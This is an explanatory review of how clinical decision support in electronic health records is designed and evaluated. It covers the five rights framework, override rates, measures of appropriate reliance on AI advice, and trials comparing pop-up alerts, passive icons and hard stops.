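# Clinical decision support interfaces that preserve clinician judgment

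## What is clinical decision support, and what does preserving judgment mean?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional form, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerized store of medical knowledge and shows the result to the clinician, who decides. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other systems and were often confined to universities. They also raised questions about physicians' autonomy and who is at fault when a doctor follows a flawed recommendation. Most CDS is now part of the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patient data and clinicians place orders.

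Designers usually present CDS as an aid to judgment. *Local, Early, and Precise*, which describes a system for child and adolescent mental health services, states that such software should guide practitioners without replacing their clinical judgment. Researchers have to test whether a given screen achieves this, and the result depends on the display as well as the accuracy of the advice. A correct warning doesn't help if nobody reads it, and a wrong diagnosis presented persuasively can lead a doctor to abandon a correct one. An interface preserves judgment if clinicians accept good advice, reject bad advice, and keep the means and skill to tell them apart. Researchers can measure this at least partly.

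### One alert from start to finish

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied medication alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. One alert concerns levofloxacin, an antibiotic whose dose depends on how well the kidneys work. The patient's age, weight and laboratory results are already in the record when a physician enters an order for 750 mg. The software compares the order with a database of rules that an outside company supplies and updates every week. If the order meets a rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and a line of text appears before the physician confirms. The physician can change the dose, drop the order or carry on without responding. Carrying on is an override, a decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. The hospital's data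 warehouse stores the order and the alert, so an analyst can later check whether the order changed.

Events other than an order can also trigger CDS. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a plug-in for general practitioners' records that also reacts when the doctor opens a record, a laboratory value arrives or someone registers a new diagnosis. It then sends a year of laboratory data, the current medication and the list of diagnoses to a remote server, where a rule engine evaluates them. *Beyond the threshold* sets out a taxonomy by Wright and colleagues that treats triggers, input data and interventions as separate parts of a CDS system. This separation is useful in practice because an out-of-date diagnosis list will produce a wrong alert even when the rule is correct.

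The levofloxacin warning is a rule-based alert. People wrote its condition, and a clinician can in principle check that condition against the patient. A predictive score comes from a statistical model. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that recalculates every five minutes the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and shows high-risk patients on a dashboard for rapid-response nurses. Image-reading AI classifies a scan or photograph, for instance in breast-cancer screening. A language-model adviser answers a clinical question in words. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes CORA, which Chanda, Wies and colleagues built for dermatology. It searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports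 and returns an answer with the passages it cites.

### The choices a designer can vary

Any of these systems can deliver the same advice in different ways. Designers often use a checklist called the five rights (the right information, person, format, channel and time), and trials compare displays that differ on one or more of these points.

Interruption has had the most attention. An interruptive alert, usually a pop-up, requires the clinician to answer or dismiss it before continuing work. A passive display, such as an icon or a score in a side panel, does not interrupt work. A hard stop prevents an action outright or permits it only with a third party's approval. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, use "hard stop" more broadly, for any alert that the user has to interact with before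 proceeding. They reviewed 106 randomized trials of CDS inside working EHRs. Of these, 96 tested alerts, and 80 of the 96 used interruptive ones, so there is much less randomized evidence on non-interruptive designs.

Advice can reach clinicians before or after they make a decision. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, a trial protocol for the same general-practice plug-in, distinguishes a consulting mode, in which the plug-in advises before the decision, from a critiquing mode, in which it comments after the doctor departs from a recommendation. The recipient can also vary. A sepsis score may go to the bedside nurse, a physician, a pharmacist or a separate response team, who can each act on it differently.

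The information an interface shows can also be case-level or population-level. Case-level information concerns the prediction for one patient, such as a highlighted region of the image, the factors that contributed, or the model's confidence. Population-level information concerns the model's record over many patients, such as its error rate in a subgroup. Amusa and colleagues note that published reports of prediction models in use often leave out the thresholds, the update intervals and what the screen looked like, which makes it hard to tell which choice produced a result.

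A model that estimates risk from 0 to 100% needs a threshold before it can send an alert, and three figures describe its performance at that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. Lowering the threshold flags more patients with the condition, but also more patients without it. PPV depends on both the model and how common the condition is, so alerts from the same software can be fairly trustworthy in an intensive care unit and mostly wrong on a general ward.

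### Why the override rate is a poor guide

The share of alerts that clinicians override is a poor measure of their judgment, though it is the easiest figure to take from hospital records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of medication alerts, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. In the studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate, reviewers approved between 29.4% and 100% of them.

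The Seoul data show how the override rate can mislead. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 alerts. Physicians had overridden 355 of them (92.9%), but only 28 of the 382 alerts suited the patient's condition, and the reviewers judged the physicians' response appropriate in 353 cases. Physicians wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. If a hospital had tried to lower the override rate by pressing doctors to comply, it would have been asking them to follow 340 alerts that they were right to override. These counts are somewhat uncertain because the reviewers agreed only moderately about the alerts (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less about the responses (0.28).

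The log can also be wrong about what the physician did. Park and colleagues drew 182 of their 382 cases from alerts that the log classed as accepted because the order had changed. Patient records showed that many physicians had entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. By subtraction, at least 155 of those 182 "accepted" alerts were overrides. The 92.9% override rate is not the department's overall rate, because the researchers chose 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode. Reasons for overrides can be missing too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, and for 37.7% nobody had documented or selected a reason.

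A low override rate would be no more reassuring, because it could reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In a log, automation bias looks the same as good compliance.

### Two rates of reliance

The log doesn't show what answer the clinician would have given without the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore measure reliance by having each person answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. They leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because no one can tell whether the person relied on the software or on themselves. They then calculate a rate for each of the two remaining kinds of case, in which the first answer and the advice disagree.

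- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was at first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was at first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both rates range from 0 to 1 and should be high. Strong automation bias would produce a high first rate and a second rate near zero.

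An example with invented numbers shows why one needs both. Suppose clinicians judge 100 cases. They and the software are both right in 50 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the software is right in 20, and only the clinicians are right in the other 20, so each alone is right in 70% of cases. Two interfaces present the same advice, and clinicians never change an answer that the advice agrees with.

| Invented example | Interface A | Interface B |
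|---|---|---|
| Initial errors corrected by right advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right from the start, with advice that agreed | 50 | 50 |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 74% |

Clinicians gave up 12 right answers with interface A and 4 with interface B, but a trial that reported only accuracy would report the same result for both. The difference becomes serious once the model changes. Suppose the model's accuracy drops to 50%, so that both are right in 40 cases, only the software in 10 and only the clinicians in 30. If the clinicians' two rates stay the same, accuracy falls to 60% with interface A and 68% with interface B, and the clinicians would have done better without the software. Suppose instead that the model improves to 85%, with both right in 60 cases, only the software in 25 and only the clinicians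 in 10. At the same two rates, accuracy is 84% with interface A and 78% with interface B. Real clinicians might notice a change in the model and adjust, but accuracy measured before the change doesn't show which interface would do better after it.

Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in real doctors. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then with CORA, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The two reliance rates were 64.3% and 64.6%. These rates don't cover every change, because only 17 of the 23 harmful changes followed wrong advice. By subtraction, the other six came in cases where the physician and the software had initially agreed on the right answer.

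Not all studies measure reliance this way, which makes their results hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, ten used an older one and two used a third. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the three approaches. If a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. Raees and Papangelis also warn against substituting trust questionnaires for measures of reliance, since trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so applying most of this work to physicians requires some caution.

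Clinical judgment involves more than accepting or rejecting an answer. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, had 25 physicians think aloud over complex sepsis cases and found that pieces of AI information prompted them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the case. A count of switched answers can miss this reasoning entirely. The two rates also require a known correct answer, which treatment decisions often lack. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) instead had five sepsis experts score every possible treatment for each case in advance. Physicians without advice picked an optimal one in only 47.1% of decisions. So the two rates are probably best for diagnosis and other questions with a checkable answer, and a graded score fits treatment better.

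### What different studies can show

The sepsis experiment is a vignette study, in which clinicians decide on written or recorded cases instead of treating live patients. Its 228 physicians each worked through four to six cases, with AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. A reader study, such as the one on CORA, similarly has clinicians interpret stored images or cases with and without the system. Both designs are well suited to measuring reliance rates because researchers can collect an unaided answer and include wrong advice without hurting anyone. But the conditions are artificial. Physicians in the sepsis study took a median of 106 seconds per case, with no patient waiting. Chanda and colleagues also concede that showing each question twice cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of a second look.

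Randomized trials in live records give the strongest evidence that a display changes care. In 55 of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the investigators randomized clusters, such as whole clinics, instead of individual patients. This guards against spillover, since a doctor who has seen an alert for one patient may treat the next patient differently even without an alert. But live software does not normally collect the doctor's answer before showing advice, so a trial can measure the net effect of a display and still leave both reliance rates unknown. As primary outcomes, 60 of the 106 trials used only process measures, such as whether the doctor placed the recommended order, and not patient outcomes. Only 14 of the alert trials examined alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many irrelevant or repeated alerts.

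Before-and-after studies compare a hospital's results before and after a system went live. They are weaker evidence of cause because staffing, patients and other improvement projects change over the same months. Amusa and colleagues cite a surgical intensive care unit where the time to antibiotics in septic shock fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6 after a new alert. The alert also let nurses page a resident, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from the on-screen message and how much from the staff who came.

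## What do the five rights ask of a designer?

The physician Jerome Osheroff first presented the five rights in 2006 and published them formally in a 2009 book on medication use, according to the CDS/PI Collaborative, a group that applied them in quality-improvement projects. He built on the Five Rights of Medication Administration, a checklist for giving drugs safely. Levick and Osheroff (2014) explain each right in *A Clinical Decision Support Implementation Guide*. The right information is evidence-based, suitable for guiding action and relevant to the situation. The right people can be any members of the care team, patients or their caretakers. The right format might be an alert, an order set (a prepared group of orders that a clinician can place together), a documentation form or a reference text. The right channel might be the EHR, the patient's own health record or a messaging system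 on a phone. The right time is when someone most needs the advice to decide or act.

Format and channel are easy to confuse. The format is how the advice is presented, and the channel is the system that delivers it, so the same alert could appear in the EHR or on a phone.

Levick and Osheroff want designers to map the whole process of care before choosing any of the five rights. They write that people too often begin by requesting an alert when something earlier in the process, such as an improved form at the first assessment, might work better. They would reserve interruptive alerts as a "safety net" for cases where other approaches have failed to produce the desired action.

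In the United States, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main public insurance programs, recommend the framework. The commentator William Hyman notes that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality required it in a call for proposals.

### Five choices in one alert

During the COVID pandemic, the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York built an alert that prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients who might have the disease. It became the health system's most frequent interruptive alert. Fallon, Haralambides and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert*, describe how they used the five rights to replace it in the hospitals' acute care areas. Both versions ran inside the EHR, so the table's example of a poor channel is invented. The other entries come from the old and new designs.

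| Right | Poor choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One symptom on the arrival questionnaire is enough to trigger the advice | The clinician has marked the patient as symptomatic and nobody has ordered precautions yet |
| Person | Anyone who opens the chart, including staff not treating the patient | The clinician ordering the COVID test |
| Format | A red pop-up | A precautions order already added to the test order |
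| Channel | A text message, after which the clinician must go back to the EHR to act | The EHR's ordering screen |
| Time | When the chart opens | While the clinician is ordering the test |

The team tried two other changes first. They added a "Not on Care Team" button for staff who were seeing the alert by mistake, but the number of alerts went up because the button let people past the pop-up without suppressing it, so it fired again the next time they opened the chart. The team then required two symptoms instead of one. Alerts fell, but so did the share of symptomatic admitted patients with precautions ordered, from 23% to 14%. That share rose, to 61%, only after the order panel replaced the pop-up. Alerts across the health system fell from a median of 8,206 a week to 1,449, with the pop-up still running in outpatient clinics. Clinicians went from ordering precautions an average of 19.7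 minutes after the test to ordering them 1.3 minutes before it.

These are large changes, but there was no comparison group, and Fallon and colleagues acknowledge that vaccination and the local spread of COVID could have altered how doctors ordered tests. The last step also changed the trigger, recipient, format and timing all at once, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. The added order may account for much of the change, since a clinician only had to leave it in place.

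### Three mistimed alerts

Redesign projects single out timing more often than any other right. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (Wilson, Bain and colleagues, 2025) reports on three interruptive alerts in a large safety-net health system, which treats patients whether or not they can pay.

The first alert prompted clinicians to screen patients for HIV, but not when they were ordering laboratory tests. After the team moved it to that point, it fired 87% less often, and monthly screening orders rose about 28%, from 3,561 to 4,547. The second, an administrative alert, reappeared too soon. A four-hour lockout cut firings by 86% while compliance held steady. The third alert flagged discrepancies in measurements of a child's head circumference, even during telehealth visits, when the clinician could not remeasure. The team restricted it to in-person visits, which removed a major source of frustration.

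We can learn fairly little from the drops in firing, because an alert with a narrower trigger will fire less whatever clinicians think of it. The HIV result is more informative, because screening increased with far fewer interruptions. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison of order counts, so other changes could account for some of the increase.

Other projects have found it harder to identify any right time. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2012) reports clinicians' complaints that some alerts came too early in a visit and others too late. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, written by the developers of an opioid-prescribing alert, explains why both complaints can be fair. A warning about a patient's risk at the start of a visit could bias the whole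 conversation, while a warning after the doctor has written the prescription disrupts the work and is easy to ignore.

### Does following the five rights make a system work?

The best-known evidence on what makes CDS succeed is older than the framework. Kawamoto and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomized trials, of which 68% found a significant improvement in practice. They checked each system for 15 features and found four that independently predicted success:

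- The system gave its advice automatically, as part of the clinician's workflow (P < 0.00001).
- It recommended an action and did not only assess the patient (P = 0.019).
- It gave the advice at the time and place of the decision (P = 0.026).
- It ran on a computer (P = 0.029).

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. By subtraction, a little under half of the other systems did. The four features correspond roughly to the right information, channel and time. They don't cover who receives the advice or whether it comes as a pop-up or an order set.

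This was a comparison between trials, and trials of automatic systems may differ from the rest in many other ways. In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by collecting 66 controlled studies that directly compared CDS with and without a given factor. Automatic advice again increased adherence to recommended practice more than advice that clinicians had to request, and the reviewers call the difference large (at least 20 percentage points on their scale). Showing advice on a screen instead of on paper gave a moderate gain, between 10 and 20 points.

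The results were weaker for Kawamoto's second feature, explicit recommendations. Only one study in the main analysis compared them with less explicit advice, and adherence differed by −0.4 points. One study isn't enough to overturn the earlier finding, and 43 of the 66 studies had a high risk of bias. Still, automatic delivery is the only one of these features with strong support from both kinds of review.

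Even a well-supported feature doesn't guarantee much benefit. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. CDS raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so CDS would raise the figure to about 45%. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood-pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points. A recent review, *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, gives this last figure as 3%, which is ten times too high.

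Improvement varied very widely around the average. In the best quarter of trials it ranged from 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain why. Systems that let the clinician carry out the recommended action from within the advice did 4.4 points better than those that did not, and systems that required a reason for declining did 4.8 points better. Effects were also larger in trials in children and in trials where few patients had been receiving the recommended care to begin with, but accounting for these two characteristics left the variation essentially unchanged. Kwan and colleagues conclude that achieving worthwhile improvements is "largely a case of trial and error" and call for more head-to-head trials of design features.

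None of these reviews compared systems that met all five rights with systems that did not, so the five rights as a set are expert consensus, with good evidence for parts of one or two of them. *Tasks and Key Lessons HIMSS 2012 CDS Guidebook*, which summarizes the 2012 guidebook by Osheroff and colleagues, advises readers to recognize the limits of the evidence on when and how CDS is useful, and to supplement it with best practices and the insights of peers. Amusa and colleagues write more confidently that the evidence suggests prediction models are valuable only through carefully designed CDS aligned with the five rights. But theirs is a narrative review of deployments that differed in model, staffing and setting, so it can't isolate the effect of alignment.

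The five rights would also be hard to test as a set, because people often decide whether a choice was "right" after seeing how it turned out. *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls* describes an alert that identified older patients at high risk of falling and offered a short order set for exercise programs. Clinicians often cancelled or deferred it. The developers concluded that they had met four of the five rights but missed on timing, since the alert fired when the clinician opened the encounter, sometimes before the patient had arrived. That explanation is plausible, but if every disappointing alert is assumed to have missed one of the five, no result could count against the framework. For a fair test, designers would need to commit to the right time, format and recipient before launch.

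### What the checklist leaves out

The five rights give designers no way to trade one against another. Rochester's two-symptom rule made the information more specific but reached fewer of the patients who needed precautions. The choices also depend on each other. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study of a prompt for a heart-failure drug, a first-year resident saw why a pop-up could be useful, while a second-year resident, who reviewed every patient's checklist at the end of the day, preferred the noninterruptive version. A designer may therefore have to decide who will receive the prompt before choosing its format.

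Miller (2005) had already proposed a scheme that classifies decision support by its type, by when it enters the workflow and by how disruptive it is, with six levels of disruption. A designer who uses the scheme has to state how much interruption the advice justifies. The five rights include disruption under "format" and "time" instead of listing it separately.

Levick and Osheroff address trade-offs, but outside the five rights. They advise hospitals to weigh the number of patients affected and the severity of the problem against development cost, clinicians' time and alert fatigue. They say CDS should, at a minimum, achieve its goal without making the workflow worse. They also recommend combining several interventions so that no single screen has to suit every person and moment. This is sensible, but it leaves each hospital to set its own weights, and hospitals set them differently. An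 informatician who spoke to Ash and colleagues thought that constantly interrupting clinicians was a much bigger downside than missing alerts, and one site had turned off all its alerts. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, *The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Five Rights*, ranks information and timing above the other rights but offers no data to support the ranking.

A more serious gap is that the five rights don't explicitly require the advice to be correct. "Evidence-based" and "pertinent to this circumstance" could be read to imply accuracy, and for a fixed rule that is nearly enough. But some of a predictive model's alerts will be wrong however good the evidence behind it, and the definition of the right information doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require the designer to show one. Amusa and colleagues add that timing becomes less clear when a model continually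 revises its forecast, hours before a patient looks ill. The designer then has to choose when to alert anyone and how to show a changing risk.

Clinicians have extended the first right to cover some of this. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert*, researchers asked hospital staff about a planned warning of low blood sugar and sorted the answers under the five rights. The answers under "right information" included requests for high accuracy from the first day, the reason the alert had fired, and the share of past patients with the same predicted risk who went on to have an episode. One resident wanted a button to report an alert as inaccurate, so that someone would review it. Osheroff's own extension, the "LHS 5 Rights", which he first set out in 2019, instead applies the same five headings to the whole cycle by which a health system turns data into evidence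 and evidence into guidance.

The five rights also give little help with deciding when a clinician should disagree. The studies built on them mostly count orders placed and alerts fired, and these counts can't separate automation bias from good compliance. The Rochester panel shows how a design could encourage such bias, because an order that is already in place is as easy to accept when it is wrong as when it is right. A mistake with infection precautions usually has modest consequences, but the same design applied to a drug dose could do real harm. Osheroff defines the "right time" as the moment of greatest need, which doesn't settle whether advice should come before or after the clinician's own diagnosis.

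A US government checklist, *Tasks for CDS Implementation*, partly fills this gap. Alongside the five rights, it calls for a reason that is easy to understand, the supporting data needed for the decision, and a way to record medical or patient reasons for an exception, such as a patient's refusal of treatment. A box for reasons lets clinicians record legitimate disagreement, but requiring them to fill it in also makes disagreeing slower than complying. Kwan and colleagues found a 4.8-point advantage for systems that required a reason, which may have arisen because doctors reconsidered or because they complied to avoid typing one.

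## When should advice interrupt, block an order or stay in the background?

A passive display, a pop-up and a hard stop differ in how easily a clinician can miss the advice and how much work it takes to reject it.

### One warning, three displays

Suppose a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking both drugs makes bleeding much more likely. If the warning sits behind an icon, the doctor can sign the order without seeing it. A pop-up is usually a "soft stop", which lets the doctor go ahead after acknowledging the warning or giving a reason. A "hard stop" would block the order, perhaps until the doctor met a condition. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of requiring the doctor to speak to a pharmacist first.

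Some studies use "hard stop" more loosely, for any alert that requires a response. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term this way, and uses "soft stop" for alerts that prescribers can close without making a decision. Readers who see that a "hard stop" worked should therefore check whether it blocked orders or only required a response.

Passive displays also differ in how easily clinicians can see them. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a colored alert at the side of the screen in operating rooms at the University of California, San Francisco. Its developers contrast it with alerts that clinicians must scroll to find. They rejected a pop-up partly because it might appear while the anesthesia team was dealing with an emergency.

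### A pop-up against an icon

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared the two milder displays in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, although some neurological conditions, such as Huntington disease, raise it. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the EHR randomly assigned the visit to one of the two displays. It assigned 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

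In the pop-up arm, a window opened and an icon appeared in the panel that summarizes the patient's record. Closing the window left the icon in place. In the passive arm, only the icon appeared, labeled "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over it opened the same window. The model, the message and the possible responses were identical, so the arms differed only in whether the window opened by itself.

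| Vanderbilt trial | Pop-up and icon | Icon alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Documented, as a share of decisions to screen | 52% | 92% |

The odds ratio for choosing to screen was 17.7 (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8), adjusted for visits that shared a clinician. Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but an odds ratio this far above 1 is larger than the ratio of the rates when an outcome is common. The rate of choosing to screen differed about elevenfold, and the rate of documented assessments differed about sixfold.

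The drop from elevenfold to sixfold comes from the 58 pop-up visits in which a clinician chose to screen but the notes contained no assessment. Some of these clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers. Others may have meant to ask later and forgotten, or chosen to screen just to close the window quickly. The records don't show which of these happened, but only the first would have helped the patient. A hospital that counted clicks would have credited the pop-up with nearly twice as many assessments as the notes contained.

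The 92% in the passive arm is based on only 12 clinicians, who had probably already decided to screen, since they had to notice the icon, hover over it and choose to act. It therefore doesn't show that passive displays make doctors more conscientious. Per 100 visits, the pop-up still produced about 18 more documented assessments than the icon.

The icon arm appears to have done worse than the same clinics did a year earlier without the system, when clinicians documented an assessment in 64 of 832 comparable visits (8%). The difference may come from how assessments were counted, because every assessment counted in the trial followed a decision to screen made through the alert. If clinicians also assessed some patients without using the alert, the trial figures are too low in both arms.

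The trial also cannot show whether the clinicians who declined to screen were wrong. The model's average estimate was about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. Diagnostic codes and chart review showed no attempts, documented suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or attempts may have gone unrecorded. Walsh and colleagues did not design the trial to detect a change in suicide attempts, and they call for a larger one that could.

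### Being noticed is only part of the effect

When the 295 clinicians did not act in the icon arm, they may have disagreed with the advice or overlooked it. A usability study at NYU Langone Health, *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, suggests that oversight is common. Twelve hospital clinicians worked through an invented case of a patient with heart failure who was not receiving an ACE inhibitor, a standard drug for the condition. Each tried two versions of the decision support in random order. One opened a window when the clinician started to order laboratory tests, and the other put a link to the same window in a sidebar checklist.

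Seven of the 12 participants did not quickly notice the sidebar link, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven had already used the pop-up version, so they had just seen the message the link led to. But some participants said they paid little attention to pop-ups, and one resident described moving straight past them to the dismiss button. Several suggested combining the two approaches, with a checklist item that turns into a pop-up if nobody has dealt with it by the end of the day.

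This laboratory study tested usability and didn't measure prescribing, so it can't support the claim Walsh and colleagues cite it for, that interruptive alerts change behavior more. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* gives more direct evidence from working clinics, where providers responded far more to interruptive alerts than to noninterruptive ones. Providers saved no time by postponing the interruptive alert instead of completing it, partly because it fired again.

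A pop-up can also make the recommended action easier. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026) studied an alert for bacterial sinusitis at Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The local guideline called for five days of amoxicillin-clavulanate, or five days of doxycycline for patients with a penicillin allergy. The alert fired when a clinician signed for a different drug or a longer course. It displayed both recommended prescriptions with the five days already filled in, and the clinician could keep the original order by indicating that the patient needed an alternative.

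Optimal prescribing rose from 7% of patients in April to August 2024 to 30% in the same months of 2025. Comparing the same months limits error from seasonal differences. A general improvement in sinusitis care is also a less likely explanation, because the share of patients who received supportive treatments such as nasal sprays hardly changed (66% and 71%). However, this before-and-after comparison did not adjust for differences between patients. It also can't separate the effect of the interruption from that of the ready-made prescription, which may account for much of the increase.

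Even with the alert, 70% of patients received something other than the recommended treatment. More importantly, the study did not check whether patients needed an antibiotic. Boettcher and colleagues acknowledge that most diagnoses of acute sinusitis are wrong and don't call for one. The alert fired after the clinician had decided to prescribe, and it covered only the drug and the duration. A patient with a viral infection who received five days of the recommended antibiotic would count as a success. Alerts triggered by an order generally have this weakness, because they can correct the details of a decision without addressing the more important mistake.

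### Where a passive display did better

In the University of Rochester's COVID project, clinicians ordered infection precautions for more patients after an order panel replaced the pop-up, which seems to contradict the Vanderbilt result. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* calls the panel passive, but it worked very differently from Vanderbilt's icon because the precautions were already part of the test order that the clinician was completing. Clinicians didn't have to find the advice, and they accepted it if they did nothing.

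At Vanderbilt, no screening took place if the clinician did nothing. Screening was also much harder to automate than an order for infection precautions, which software can add, because a clinician has to hold the conversation about suicide. The passive displays in these studies therefore differ in at least two ways that matter more than the absence of a pop-up: whether the advice is on the screen where the clinician is already working, and whether following it takes less effort than ignoring it.

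Urgency matters as well. An icon noticed at the end of the day is adequate for suggesting a long-term heart drug, but useless for warning about an intravenous dose that is about to be given. Rochester's outpatient clinics kept the pop-up because staff needed to identify possible COVID patients at check-in and quickly move them into a room.

The old Rochester alert was also a poor example of a pop-up because it appeared at the wrong time and reached many of the wrong people. The hospitals had built it quickly in an emergency, with no plan for evaluating or retiring it. Its replacement shows that a well-placed passive design can work better than a badly placed interruptive one, but not how a pop-up would have performed at the moment of the test order. After the change, 39% of symptomatic patients still had no precautions ordered.

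Randomized evidence for passive displays is scarce. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts at the point of prescribing. Four used only passive alerts. All four reported better prescribing, and one, a study of trends over time, also found less kidney impairment, but none was a randomized trial. Among studies of interruptive alerts, 8 of the 12 randomized trials (67%) found a benefit, compared with 88% of the non-randomized studies. If non-randomized designs overstate the benefit of interruptive alerts, they may also overstate the benefit of passive ones.

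### What happened when a hospital nearly blocked an order

The warfarin example comes from a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical center, Strom considered the interaction one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so it was a strong candidate for a block. The researchers built what they called a nearly hard stop, which blocked the order for the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

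Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a nearly-hard-stop alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The trial recorded 342 alerts over about six months. Clinicians in the nearly-hard-stop group gave the "desired response" to 57.2% of alerts, against 13.5% in the control group, which is a very large effect for a drug alert.

The university's ethics board then ended the trial early because four patients in the intervention group had not received drugs when they needed them, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the patients came to harm. But the four delays came from only 194 alerts, and a missed blood thinner can lead to a stroke, while a missed antibiotic can let an infection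 spread.

The outcome measure obscured this problem. It counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, even if the clinician had given up on a treatment the patient needed. It also counted every override as an error, although some patients, such as certain people with HIV, have good reason to take both drugs. After the trial, about 300 patients a year were still receiving the combination at the university's hospitals. By then the hospitals had returned to a system in which a pharmacist calls when a clinician orders both drugs and can ask why the patient needs them.

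The ethics board had at first rejected the study because its members thought the new alert would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave a control group without it.

### Hard stops beyond one trial

Later studies give hard stops a better record, at least for changing what clinicians do. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that process measures improved in 79% of studies and outcomes in 88%. It also reports that only half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit, so the 88% is hard to interpret as evidence that patients did better. Individual successes included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic drug reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for back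 pain.

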